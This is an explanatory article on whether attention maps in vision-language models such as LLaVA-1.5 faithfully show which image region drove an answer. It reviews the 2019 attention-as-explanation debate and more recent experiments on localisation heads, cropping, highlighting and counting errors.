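# Does attention to an image region show what a vision-language model used to answer?

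## What an attention map records, and what reading out means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes text and an image converted into tokens, and answers in text. Like most current language models, it relies on attention, in which each position in the input gathers information from other positions in shares that add up to one. Researchers can record the shares that fall on the image and overlay them on it as a heat map. This heat map, called an attention map, is among the most common tools for explaining which parts of the image the model used to answer.

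Suppose a photograph shows a breakfast table with a mug, a newspaper and a donut on a plate. A user asks "What is on the plate?", the model answers "A donut", and the attention map is bright over the donut and dark almost everywhere else. Most people will conclude that the model took its answer from the bright region. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of map, gives two examples of people who need to know which part of an image an answer came from: a radiologist reading a generated report and an auditor checking a claim. If the bright region is the source, they can check the answer by checking that region. If it is not, the map makes them more likely to trust an answer that may have come from another part of the image, or from what the model has learned about what is usually on plates.

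### From image patches to an answer

Most of the relevant experiments use decoder-based models, in which one language model processes image and text as a single sequence. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple example, the open model LLaVA. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into square patches and produces a feature vector for each. A learned matrix then projects each feature vector to the length of the vectors that represent words. The language model processes the resulting vectors, called image tokens, in the same way as words.

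The successor LLaVA-1.5 joins a 24-layer vision encoder to a 32-layer language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The encoder takes images 336 pixels wide and divides them into a 24 by 24 grid of 14-pixel patches, so one photograph becomes 576 image tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning* mentions two other ways to connect image and text, the extra cross-attention layers in Flamingo and the small intermediate network, or Q-former, in BLIP-2.

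A decoder lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the order of image and text matters. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes that the image tokens often sit in the middle of the instruction, with text before and after them. When the question follows the image, it can't influence the image tokens, and their hidden states (the vectors the model holds for each position after each layer) are the same whether the user asks about the plate or the newspaper. Any selection of the donut over the mug has to happen at the text positions after the image, when they draw on the image tokens.

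Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula for this gathering. For one attention head, written out for a single position $i$, it reads:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Position $i$ gathers information, $j$ is a position it gathers from, and $m$ runs over every position up to and including $i$. The head multiplies the hidden state at $i$ by a learned matrix to get the query $q_i$. Two other learned matrices turn the hidden state at $j$ into a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key match. Queries and keys have $d_k$ components each, and dividing the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax exponentiates each score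 and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives attention weights $a_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The attention output $o_i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each scaled by its weight.

Every layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs, passes them through one more learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state at $i$. A feed-forward network then transforms the hidden state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next word, here "donut".

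An attention map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ but not the value vectors $v_j$. This omission matters because value vectors differ, and a large weight on a short one contributes very little to the output. The softmax also makes the weights sum to one even when nothing in the input is relevant, and some image tokens, called visual attention sinks, receive a large share whatever the question is.

### The choices inside a map

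For a single text position, each head in each layer of LLaVA-1.5 produces 576 attention weights on the image, one per patch. A heat map shows only one number per patch, so whoever draws it must choose which position supplies the query, which layers and heads to keep, and how to scale the remaining weights. Published maps differ in all of these choices.

Attention maps differ first in which token positions they trace attention from. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) averages the attention from the generated answer tokens to the image. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) traces attention between image tokens, keeps the links above a threshold and counts how many run through the relevant region. This second kind of map concerns how patches exchange information, and it may not resemble a map of what the answer tokens gathered.

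Whether an attention map highlights the object at all can depend on which heads it includes. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares three averages for the same images, on tasks where the model has to locate an object that a phrase describes. Attention concentrates on the object when averaged over all heads or over just 20 that the paper singles out, but the concentration largely disappears when those 20 are excluded. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) takes its maps from two heads in a single layer. *AnswerMap* tests three conventional versions: the last layer, a "rollout" that multiplies attention through all layers, and the best layer, chosen by trying every layer on 200 examples with known locations. Picking the best layer is a sensible way to test attention fairly, but it also means that known object locations helped select the map.

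In models with a connector such as the Q-former, image information passes through the connector's attention before the language model's. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) therefore pairs each connector layer with each language-model layer. BLIP-2 has 6 connector layers and 24 language-model layers of the relevant kinds, which gives 144 candidate maps for one answer.

*Thinking Without Images* runs the model a second time with a generic request to describe the image, subtracts the resulting map from the map for the actual question, and rescales what is left to the range from 0 to 1. The subtraction removes brightness that has nothing to do with the question. It can also remove the donut, if the donut is the most prominent thing on the table and draws as much attention under the generic request. The rescaling hides absolute size, so a patch with 0.001 of the weight looks as bright as a patch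 with 0.5 if each is the maximum of its own map. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the attention on a marked target by the attention on background windows of the same area, so that 1 means no preference. But this ratio can be high even when the image as a whole receives almost no attention.

None of these recipes is wrong, but each measures something slightly different, and the captions rarely make the differences clear. *Thinking Without Images* describes its map as emphasising regions "whose contribution increases specifically for the target question." The procedure measures an increase in attention, and it is still in question whether more attention means more contribution.

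### Three things "the model read it" can mean

A person who says that the model read the donut may have any of three claims in mind.

The first is that content was carried, meaning that some head moved information from the donut's image tokens to another position through the weighted sum above. The second is that information about the donut is decodable, meaning that a separate tool, such as a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can recover it from the model's internal vectors. The third is that the model used the information, so that a different object on the plate would have led to a different answer.

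Being able to decode information from a model's activations is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to use it. Suppose an image shows a mug and a plate, and the question is about the plate. The mug's colour may be decodable at the mug's own image tokens but never reach other positions. It may also reach the final position without affecting the answer. Conversely, a classifier may fail to recover information that the model does use, if the model stores it in a form too complicated for the classifier.

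Here, a region is *read out* when its information reaches the computation that produces the answer and affects the answer. Whether that information can be decoded from the model's activations is not part of the definition. This standard is stricter than the one used in most captions for attention maps.

### The inference as four premises

With that definition, the step from "the map is bright on the donut" to "the model read out the donut" needs four premises:

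1. *Measurement.* The map truly shows attention on the region.
2. *Content.* The attention weight carries content, in that the value vectors behind it add something substantial to the attention output.
3. *Route.* That content concerns the region, and it reaches the position where the model produces its answer.
4. *Dependence.* The answer depends on that content.

Any of the choices just described can make the measurement premise fail. The content premise fails when the bright patch is a sink or has a short value vector. The route premise is less certain than it looks, because an image token is tied to a place only by where it started. Patches exchange information through many layers of the vision encoder before the language model receives them, so the token at the donut's position may hold information about the whole table, and a token over the newspaper may hold some about the donut. Content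 can also reach the answer indirectly. If the word "plate" in the question picks up the donut's content and the final position picks it up from there, a map drawn from the final position can be dark over a region that the model did read out.

Dependence is the hardest to establish, partly because evidence is often redundant. If a bakery box marked "donuts" is next to the plate, covering either the donut or the box alone may leave the answer unchanged. *AnswerMap* distinguishes a necessary region, without which the answer fails, from a sufficient region, which supports the answer on its own. An attention weight measures neither necessity nor sufficiency. The paper's comparison of methods lists attention as scoring "routing", which is roughly what one would expect from the formula.

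### The 2019 dispute over text models

Doubts about using attention as an explanation are older than vision-language models. They developed in a 2019 debate about text classifiers.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs that had one attention layer on top. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

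To measure agreement, they ranked words by attention, by the gradient of the output (how sharply it responds to a small change in a word's input) and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. The gradient and deletion rankings agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that processed every word in isolation, the average τ between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

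Jain and Wallace tested different attention weights in a trained model while keeping the rest of it fixed. For one negative film review, the model originally gave the most attention to "waste", and its score was 0.01, which is strongly negative. They found a second set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. Such alternatives were easy to find across their datasets, except that when a model judged from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, altering the attention did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telltale words.

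In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their main models attended first to words and then to sentences, and they tested the sentence weights. Removing the top-weighted sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention reflects importance. But across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of documents. Serrano and Smith suspected redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic. They then removed items one after another, in order of attention or in order of gradient, until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention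 order did. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace had swapped the weights, which was to detach them from the network that computes them and search for a new set separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the model reduces them to one number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights produce the same output. They also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the given one false.

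Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. In one, they set all attention weights equal and found that on two news datasets the models did almost as well as before. On one of these, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 without. Attention that a model does not need can hardly explain its predictions, so they dropped those datasets. In another test, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to learn how much attention varies anyway. In a third, they trained whole adversary models to match the original's predictions while moving their attention as far from the original's as possible. These adversaries were as accurate as the original, though their attention moved less far than the swapped weights had.

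In the remaining test, the most interesting for this question, Wiegreffe and Pinter took attention weights from a trained model and imposed them on a much simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. On IMDb, the simple network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The adversary's weights worked just as well as the originals on one medical dataset, but on the other datasets the original weights clearly held information about which words matter that the adversary's lacked.

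The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither showed that a high attention weight shows what drove a particular decision, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone who wants the one true explanation from attention. Their results support a weaker claim, that trained attention is not arbitrary.

It is unclear how far this carries over to images. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a Transformer has many heads in many layers. But at least one cause of the problem seems to carry over. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, traced part of the problem to the encoder, which spreads information between words before attention weighs them, and a vision encoder does something similar with image patches.

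Early evidence from images also shows that a region with high attention can matter to an answer without supporting it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied an older generation of visual question answering models. In one model, they removed the 10% of image regions with the most attention and measured the model's confidence in its original answer, such as "donut". In many cases the confidence went up, so the removed regions had been counting against the answer. Attention weights cannot be negative, so an attention map can't show whether a region counts for or against an answer. This model attended to objects picked out by a separate detector, so the result doesn't establish how often this happens in current decoder-based models.

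### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, as most later work does. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The bright donut is a very plausible explanation, but that is no evidence that it is faithful.

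A heat map's usefulness to people also doesn't show that it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers that came with odd-looking maps, even though the highlighted words would have played no part in the model's reasoning.

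They also doubt that any method will be faithful without exception, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and must differ from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Even that is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says researchers can only assess faithfulness through indirect tests, whose conclusions vary across tasks and models, and calls this an open problem.

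Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-supplied answers, because those answers reflect what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well. Serrano and Smith likewise allow that a faithful explanation may belong to a wrong answer. In visual question answering, the equivalent of a human-supplied answer is the evidence region, the box that annotators draw around the part of the image that settles the question. Overlap between an attention map and that box shows that the model attended where a person would have, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

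## Whether attention falls on the region that holds the answer

The measurement premise is the easiest of the four to test. If annotators have drawn a box around the donut, a researcher can add up the attention inside the box and compare it with the attention elsewhere. The most detailed test of this kind came from research into why vision-language models do badly on small details.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* used TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs, such as "what type of drink is sold here?". The researchers marked the answer with a box by hand in 4,370 question-image pairs, keeping only pairs where the subject of the question appears once in the image. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51% when the box covered at least 5% of the image, but only 39% when it covered less than 0.5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the box to the input raised the score on the smallest boxes to 70%, so the model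 could evidently read the text once it was large enough. The researchers then used attention to test whether the model had originally failed to find the small text, or had found it but couldn't make it out.

### The attention ratio

For each image patch, they took the attention it receives from the position that produces the first word of the answer, and averaged it over the heads in each layer. They then divided this by the attention the same patch receives when the prompt is "Write a general description of the image." Like the subtraction in *Thinking Without Images*, this gives less weight to patches that draw attention under any prompt, such as the visual attention sinks that *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes.

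If $r_p$ is the resulting value for patch $p$ and $B$ is the answer's box, then

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} r_p}{\operatorname{mean}_{B'} \sum_{p \in B'} r_p}$$

where $B'$ runs over all boxes of the same size in the image. A ratio of 1 means that the answer's box gets no more than an average box. Markov's inequality helps with reading higher values. At most one box in three can hold three times the average or more, so a ratio of 3 puts the answer's box in the top third at least. A ratio of 1.2 is much weaker evidence, since up to five boxes in six could do as well.

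The researchers computed the ratio for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, all open models from 2023. In all four, the average ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers. It was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so the researchers concluded that when the models fail on small text, they have found it but can't make it out.

This is good evidence that attention is sensitive to where the answer is. TextVQA also suits the test, because written text is hard to guess from the rest of the scene. But an average over thousands of images may not hold for a single heat map, and a box with a high ratio can still get little attention in total. A box that covers 0.5% of the image and gets four times its proportional share receives only 2% of the attention on the image.

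### Cropping where attention points

In the same paper, the researchers then used the maps to improve the models. They picked one layer using a small held-out sample of TextVQA, slid windows of several sizes over that layer's map, and cropped the image at the window that stood out most from its surroundings. They gave the model this crop along with the original image and asked the question again.

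For comparison, they made crops with tools that have no access to the model's internals. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, either narrowed the crop step by step or chose among regions proposed by YOLO, an object detector, or SAM, which divides an image into segments. They also tried two methods based on gradients. The TextVQA scores, in percent, were:

| How the crop was chosen | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
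|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8 | 33.5 |
| Attention, divided by the generic prompt | 55.2 | 45.4 |
| Attention, weighted by its gradient | 56.1 | 45.7 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | 51.7 | 42.2 |
| SAM and CLIP | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| YOLO and CLIP | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| CLIP alone | 48.6 | 39.6 |

The gain from attention doesn't depend on choosing a particular layer. With the map averaged over all layers, LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.5 and InstructBLIP 44.4. Crops around the hand-drawn boxes raised LLaVA-1.5 from about 47 to 64 on the annotated questions, when the three size groups are weighted by their number of questions, so attention recovers a little under half of the gain that perfect localization would give. The method helps less with questions about counting and relations between objects because it crops only one region.

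On V\*, a set of 191 questions about very high-resolution images, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 42.4 to 62.3. Most of that gain came from computing a separate map for each block of the image. With a single map for the whole image, the score was 47.6.

### A few heads that locate objects

Drawing a box around one object is a stricter test than checking whether attention favours the right area. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, using ten open models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model an image and a phrase describing an object in it, then took the attention from the last token of the phrase, which can draw on all the words before it. The map averaged over layers and heads was sparse and noisy, but a few individual heads consistently attended to the object.

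To find such heads, they ran 1,000 image-phrase pairs through each model. They first added up each head's attention weights on the image and dropped every head whose average total fell below a threshold, 0.24 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Most heads give the image little attention. They then measured how compact each remaining map was. They marked the patches with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

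$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the share of marked patches in cluster $i$. A map with a single cluster has an entropy of 0, and a map with many scattered clusters has a high one. For each pair they listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and at the end they kept the three heads that had made the list most often.

This procedure does not use the object's location. Kang and colleagues used annotated outlines only afterwards, to check the selection, and found that the attention of heads selected more often tended to overlap better with the object. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in every model.

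They then combined the maps of the three heads into one box per image. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard dataset of such phrases, they counted a box as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 got 86.5% right, compared with 87.0% for Shikra, a model of similar size trained to output boxes. The smallest model got 73.2%. For indirect descriptions, such as "a container for drinking" instead of "a mug", the heads worked about as well as LISA, a model trained for that task.

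This is probably the strongest result in favour of attention maps. The selection used no boxes, so the result can't be an artefact of searching many heads for one that happens to match the labels.

When Kang and colleagues chose attention heads in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by both how much attention they gave the image and how compact that attention was, accuracy was 87.2%. Choosing only by the amount of attention reduced it to 23.9%, so the heads that give the image the most attention are poor guides to where the object is. Choosing only by compactness gave 31.3%. Picking the three best-looking heads separately for each image gave 67.4%, because a compact cluster of attention can fall on the wrong thing. Illustrating an answer with the cleanest map available for that image carries the same risk.

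Averaging over many heads dilutes the signal. In a related task where the heads had to outline the object, the mean score over the ten models fell from 67.1 with three heads to 58.9 with five. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, most of the concentration on the object came from 20 heads. The attention ratio also averages over heads, but its results don't conflict with these, because a map can give the right box more than its share of attention and still be too noisy to draw a box from. Dividing by the generic prompt also removes some of the noise. Still, because averaging dilutes the signal, a dark region on an averaged map is weak evidence that no head attended to it.

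### The claim that attention misses the evidence

Other papers describe visual attention as badly allocated. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from this view in *RAVE* and propose a way to reallocate attention. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* states in its introduction that models often give too little attention to informative visual evidence, but it bases this claim on earlier work on attention sinks and attention drift, not on its own measurements.

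The researchers used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. For each layer, they averaged the attention between image patches over all heads and drew a link wherever one patch's attention to another was at least 0.1. They computed the share of links with at least one end in the object's annotated box. This share averaged 13.1% over 100 correct answers and 4.2% over 100 incorrect ones.

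The gap is large, but it doesn't show that the models attended to the wrong region for the answer. The measure doesn't correct for how much of the image the object covers, and small objects may well be harder to recognise. If links ran between patches at random, an object covering 7% of the patches would touch about 13.5% of the links, and an object covering 2% would touch about 4%. A difference in size alone could therefore produce numbers much like these. POPE also includes questions about objects that aren't in the image. These objects have no box, so any such question in the sample would count as zero.

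The other, more basic problem is that the image comes before the question in the models the paper describes, so the attention between patches is the same whatever the user asks. It therefore can't reflect a search for the object in the question. It may still reflect how prominent the object is or how well the model has processed it, and either could affect the answer.

So this result doesn't contradict *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, which measured attention from the answer position, compared boxes of equal size, and found no comparable gap between right and wrong answers. For decoder-based models, the better evidence indicates that attention from the text to the image favours the relevant region, at least in some heads and on average.

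### Recovering a location and relying on it

None of this shows that the model uses the attention that points to the object. An object's location is *recoverable* from attention if someone can work it out from the attention weights. The model *relies* on a head or layer if removing that head or layer would change the answer.

Suppose a researcher computes a map for each of InstructBLIP's 192 combinations of connector layer and language-model layer, and keeps the combination whose map best matches a set of labelled boxes. If its maps also match the boxes on new images, the location can be recovered from that combination. But this match doesn't measure how much the combination contributes to the answer. The model might answer equally well without it, or depend mostly on a layer whose map looks like noise. Kang and colleagues selected heads without using boxes, which strengthens the evidence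 that the location can be recovered but still doesn't show how much those heads contribute to the answer.

Kang and colleagues also asked three of the models to state the object's location directly on RefCOCOg, which has longer phrases. The models got between 1.5% and 5.3% right, whereas boxes from the three heads got between 65% and 84%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the heads may give "only indirect support" when the model generates text in the usual way. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since writing coordinates is a separate skill that they may never have learned well. A model that can't state where the donut is may still use these heads to name it. Finding out would require disabling the heads and seeing whether the answers change, which Kang and colleagues didn't do.

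*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* reports an experiment closer to this, which replaced the attention scores in some heads and layers with random noise and measured accuracy on VMC-Bench, a collection of about 9,000 multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 normally scored 48.7%. It scored 50.7% with noise in layers 18 to 23, and 46.9% with noise in layers 12 to 17. The second range includes layer 14, which *MLLMs Know Where to Look* used for cropping and which contains the two heads that Kang and colleagues ranked highest in this model. If the model relied heavily on everything in that layer, accuracy would probably have fallen further.

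But the noise went only into the middle 60% of heads, ranked by how much attention they give to text. Localisation heads attend strongly to the image, so the noise may have missed them. Noise also can't replace attention everywhere. In layers 2 to 7 it cut accuracy to 36.3%, and in a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision, noise in all the heads of layers 21 to 27 cut accuracy from 66.8% to 30.1%. The experiment makes it risky to assume that a model needs any given layer's attention pattern, but it doesn't settle whether the model needs its localisation heads.

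The crops don't settle the question either. When a crop helps, it shows that the attention map is useful for choosing crops. The crop gives the model an enlarged view with detail that the first pass lacked, and the improvement is in the second answer. Crops from SAM and CLIP also raised accuracy, but that doesn't show that the model's first answer came from the region SAM picked out. Crops based on attention were better than those from SAM and CLIP, so attention was a better guide to where the text was. The gain must come from questions that the model got wrong at first, and on those questions attention already favoured the right box on average.

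## Right region, wrong answer

Since attention often favours the right box even on questions that models get wrong, it is tempting to conclude that the models saw the evidence and failed to use it. But whether a model read out a region and whether it answered correctly are separate matters. For the question "What is on the plate?", all four combinations are possible:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
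|---|---|---|
| Donut read out | The donut's shape and glaze lead the model to answer "A donut". | The model picks up something round and brown from the donut's image tokens and answers "A bagel". |
| Donut not read out | The model answers "A donut" because of the bakery box next to the plate. | The model answers "Toast" because toast is common at breakfast. |

The attention map could be bright over the donut in all four cases, so whether the answer is right doesn't show whether the model read out the donut. A bright map and a wrong answer aren't enough to tell which row a case belongs in.

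### Attention to the evidence on wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, asked whether vision-language models give wrong answers because they don't perceive the evidence or because they perceive it but don't use it. They first compared attention to text and image tokens in each layer. They divided the average attention per token of each kind by the average over the whole input, so a value of 0.6 means 60% of the average. In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens got less attention than text tokens in every layer, but their share grew in the deeper layers. On individual images, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly, while roughly layers 16 to 26 concentrated it on a few patches, often over the evidence.

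They then used VisualCOT, a dataset of questions with human-drawn boxes around the evidence, to compare attention on tokens inside and outside the boxes. In the deeper layers of several model families, the evidence got more attention than the rest of the image, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. They call this pattern "seeing but not believing". It is consistent with *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, which found similar attention ratios for right and wrong answers.

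Their examples include a model that refuses to answer although the evidence is visible, one that names something the image doesn't contain, and one that gets only part of the answer. The prompt may partly explain the refusals, since it included an instruction to output "I cannot answer based on the given image" if the model found no relevant evidence.

Liu and colleagues scored each layer by AUROC to find the layers that locate evidence best. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch gets more attention than a randomly chosen patch from elsewhere in the image, so chance is 50%. On 100 examples from TextVQA, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 averaged 84% over its 32 layers and 92% over its best four. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 80% over all layers and 89% over its best three, and Gemma-3-4B averaged 65% over all layers and 80% over its best. Maps from the selected layers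 averaged between 79% and 85% over four test datasets, so the choice of layers generalises fairly well.

### From attention to perception

Liu and colleagues make the disputed inference when they write that the model's attention when it answers wrongly shows that it "has indeed perceived the right evidence". They measured only attention weights, so the experiment supports only the first of the four premises, that attention falls on the region.

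Even that support is incomplete, because the evidence in such datasets is often writing, which may attract attention whatever the question is. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* corrected for this by dividing the attention under the question by the attention under a generic prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues only compared attention to the evidence with attention to the rest of the same image. They acknowledge in their appendix that attention may not fully capture how models locate evidence, and they suggest using gradients or probes as well.

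### Highlighting the evidence

Their second argument is that if a model has found the evidence but underuses it, pointing the evidence out should help. They ran the model once and averaged the attention from its selected layers into a map. To remove isolated spikes, they found each patch with more than ten times the attention of its strongest neighbour and replaced its value with the average of its neighbours. They then smoothed the map and used it to darken the image, leaving high-attention regions almost unchanged and dimming the rest to as little as half its brightness. They asked the question again with the darkened image.

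The tests covered TextVQA and three sets of questions about documents, receipts and infographics. The percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the four, were:

| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Model that supplied the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | the same model |
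| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | the same model |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | the same model |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | the same model |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |

Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues gave these models images highlighted with Qwen's attention. The largest gain, 11.1 points, therefore shows that Qwen's attention is useful to LLaVA-NeXT, but not that LLaVA-NeXT had already found the evidence itself.

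The highlighting condition also used a new prompt that told the model to use only words from the picture. On datasets where most answers are copied from the image, that instruction alone could raise exact matches. Changing only the instruction moved scores by less than a point in either direction. That comparison doesn't rule out the effect, though, because it used a different wording and dropped the request to answer directly without explanation.

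The gains are probably still largely real, but like the crops, they occur on a second pass. Because darkening adds no detail, the gains make it less likely that the original pictures were simply too coarse to read. However, the vision encoder processes the darkened picture afresh, and the new image tokens may hold details that the first set lacked. Having the model describe the image in words first, with no highlighting, also raised exact matches by 2.4 to 7.0 points. The models can evidently extract more from these images than their first answers suggest, but these results don't show whether they had already extracted it on the first pass.

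### Miscounted legs

Counting is a cleaner case because the number in an image can differ from the known one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Five proprietary models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited images. On the edited animals, their average accuracy was 2.1%, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

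In an appendix, Vo and colleagues show attention maps from the final layer of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one, the attention is on the legs of a three-legged animal, but the model gives the wrong count. They conclude that models can fail even when they attend to the correct region. The maps are examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often. A bright patch over the legs also doesn't show that the model registered the third leg as separate. The final layer is also a doubtful choice, because in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, maps for this same model had an AUROC of 75% from the final layer and 85% from the selected layers.

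Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the opposite in *CounterCount*, where wrong answers came with less attention to the evidence. Their dataset pairs 554 edited images, such as a rabbit with four ears, with ordinary versions of the same scene. Sixteen models, including several from 2026, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. Attention from the last position to the counted parts, averaged over layers, was 35.2% higher on right answers than on wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

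Part of the gap may come from the mix of images. The models gave the usual count 64 to 67% of the time when the edit had removed a part, but only 22 to 36% of the time when it had added one. A missing ear leaves little in the marked region to attend to, so these images could produce both low attention and wrong answers without one causing the other. Alzahrani and colleagues also tried raising the attention directly. In the heads that already favoured the counted parts, they doubled or tripled the weight on those parts relative to everything else, and in some settings they blocked the rest of the image. Accuracy on the edited images rose by only 3.3 points on average, even though they chose the best of twelve settings for each model. If low attention were the main cause of the errors, the gain would probably have been larger, though they note that their search over settings was limited.

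### Misplaced boxes

In some newer systems, the model writes the coordinates of a box, receives an enlarged view of that part of the image, and then answers. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, examined what happens to attention when the box is wrong. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool on V\* and kept the cases where the answer was wrong and the box hardly overlapped the correct one (less than a tenth of the total area the two boxes cover). For each layer $\ell$ and region $R$ they computed

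$$s^{(\ell)}(R) = \frac{\text{mean attention per image token in } R}{\text{mean attention per image token in the whole image}}$$

with attention averaged over heads and over the text positions, which include the question and the model's own reasoning. In the middle layers the correct region scored higher than the region the model had written down. In the late layers the order reversed. A second system, Pixel Reasoner, showed the same pattern.

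Wu and colleagues conclude that the middle layers find the evidence and that attention drifts away from it while the model writes the coordinates. They state that they use "perception" to mean attention. Their result is good evidence that the correct location can be recovered from the middle layers, much as Kang and colleagues could recover boxes from models that couldn't write them. It is weaker evidence that the drift causes the error, because the model may settle on the wrong box first and its late layers may attend there as a result. A simpler explanation for the wrong final answers is that the model enlarged the wrong part of the image and never got a close view of the right one.

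### Four explanations of one map

Suppose a model is asked how many legs a dog has in a picture of a five-legged dog. The attention map is bright on the legs, but the model answers "four". At least four explanations fit this result, and more than one may apply at once.

The vision encoder may have registered a dog's legs but not how many there were, in which case no tool should be able to recover the number from the image tokens. Vo and colleagues tested this on the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has half a billion parameters. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy, and a linear classifier on the language model's last layer still reached 89.1%. The full model scored 49.7%, about chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

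This appears to rule out missing detail in that model. However, only the pictures with an extra leg were edited in the main dataset, and if the same was true here, the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing. The model also got only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five, although the classifier was almost perfect on them. There is no usual number of rectangles in a picture, so this model evidently struggles to turn a decodable count into an answer even when prior knowledge doesn't interfere.

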